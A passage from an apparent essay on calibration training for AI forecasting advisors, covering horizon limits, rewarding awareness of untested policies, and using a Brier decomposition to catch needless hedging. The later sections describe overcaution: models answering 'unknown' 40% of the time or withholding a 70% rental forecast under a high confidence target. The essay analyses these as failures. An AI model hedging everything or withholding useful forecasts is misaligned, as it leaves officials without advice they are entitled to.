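The evidence covers weeks and months, and training over such periods can't teach calibration over decades. To see why, suppose that each year there is a 3% chance that something, such as a new housing law or a financial crisis, breaks the pattern behind a forecast. Suppose also that an advisor is right 90% of the time if the pattern holds and 50% of the time if it breaks.

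| Horizon | Chance that the pattern breaks | Honest confidence | Expected penalty for still saying 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3% | 89.9% | 0.000001 |
| 1 year | 3% | 88.8% | 0.0001 |
| 20 years | 46% | 71.8% | 0.03 |

A model that trains on one-month questions and ignores such breaks loses a millionth of a point per question, which is too little for any training method to distinguish from noise. The model could be almost perfectly calibrated on one-month questions and still be 18 percentage points too confident about 2046.

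The model may still have learned from history books that laws change and crises happen, and could apply this knowledge to long-range questions on its own. Damani's and Chandak's experiments both show that calibration training carries over to new subjects to some extent. But a longer horizon, unlike a change of subject, makes a legal change or crisis much more likely. Good calibration over weeks is therefore some reason to trust an advisor's forecast of next month's rents, but very little reason to trust its forecast of rents in 2046.

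Simulators could provide twenty-year outcomes for training, but their designers would have to choose the 3%. A developer could instead train a model only on questions that resolve within a week, then measure its overconfidence on questions that resolve in one month, six months and two years. If overconfidence grew steadily with the time to resolution, the developer could correct for it within that range. Extending the correction beyond two years would rely on an untested forecast that the trend continues.

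### Rewarding a model for knowing what is untested

Graders can't yet reward a model for being right about 2046, but they can check whether anyone has tracked the effects of a similar policy for twenty years. They could ask the model a hundred policy questions, each with a time horizon, chosen so that researchers have tracked a comparable policy for that long in only half the cases. For each question, the model would say whether such research exists, gaining a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong.

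A model scores zero if it always outputs "nobody has tested this" or never does, and 100 if it can distinguish tested policies from untested ones. The questions must include both kinds, because a grader who used only untested policies would teach the model to repeat the disclaimer every time.

The same method could cover the model's forecasting record. A model cannot discover by reflection that evaluators have checked its forecasts only up to 60 days ahead, so the developer would have to include this fact in its training or instructions. Graders could then check that the model mentions the limit when a mayor asks about 2046 and leaves it out when someone asks about next week.

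This reward would teach the model to describe its evidence correctly, but it wouldn't improve the long-range probability. It could even make a bad probability more persuasive if officials take a frank admission of limits as a sign of general reliability.

### When a model hedges everything

Training a model to express uncertainty could make it express uncertainty about everything. The Brier score doesn't encourage this by itself, since a model that reports 50% when its actual estimate is 80% adds 0.09 to its expected penalty. "Unknown" made up 40% of the answers because the reward for a good guess on a hard question was so small.

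A high confidence target is riskier because it can make the model withhold useful forecasts. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a forecast with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. A model following this rule would give the mayor no forecast about rental homes, although 70% is enough to justify a limit on conversions. High targets suit questions where the user would act only on a near-certain answer, such as the safe dose of a drug, but few long-range policy questions are like that.

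Evaluators can detect needless hedging by splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + variance of the outcomes.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. In the first section's example, the advisor who always says 50% and the one who sorts policies into 90% and 10% groups both have a perfect reliability of 0. But the sorting advisor has a resolution of 0.16 rather than 0, which lowers its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. The two advisors would look equally good if we compared only their calibration errors. *CHAIN* (2026), which presents a forecasting method for language models, reports both reliability and resolution. Its method raised resolution from 0.028 to 0.047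 and improved the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20.

These measures apply to a short answer with a number attached. The caveats in a page of advice are harder to grade, which is why Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Most policy advice is open-ended. An assistant trained for calibration could give a well-tested number for next year's rents while the surrounding paragraphs stay as vague or overconfident as before. Developers can make more of the advice gradable by having the assistant commit to checkable claims, such as how many homes will leave the rental market by year two, but its judgment about what the mayor should worry about will remain ungraded.

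Low resolution at long horizons isn't always a fault, because 2046 is harder to predict than next month. An evaluator can check whether a model's uncertainty is justified by including distant questions with fairly predictable answers. For example, people who will be 40 in 2046 are already about 20, so apart from migration, their number is easy to forecast. If a model is as unsure about that number as about rents in 2046, it is basing its uncertainty on the date rather than the evidence.
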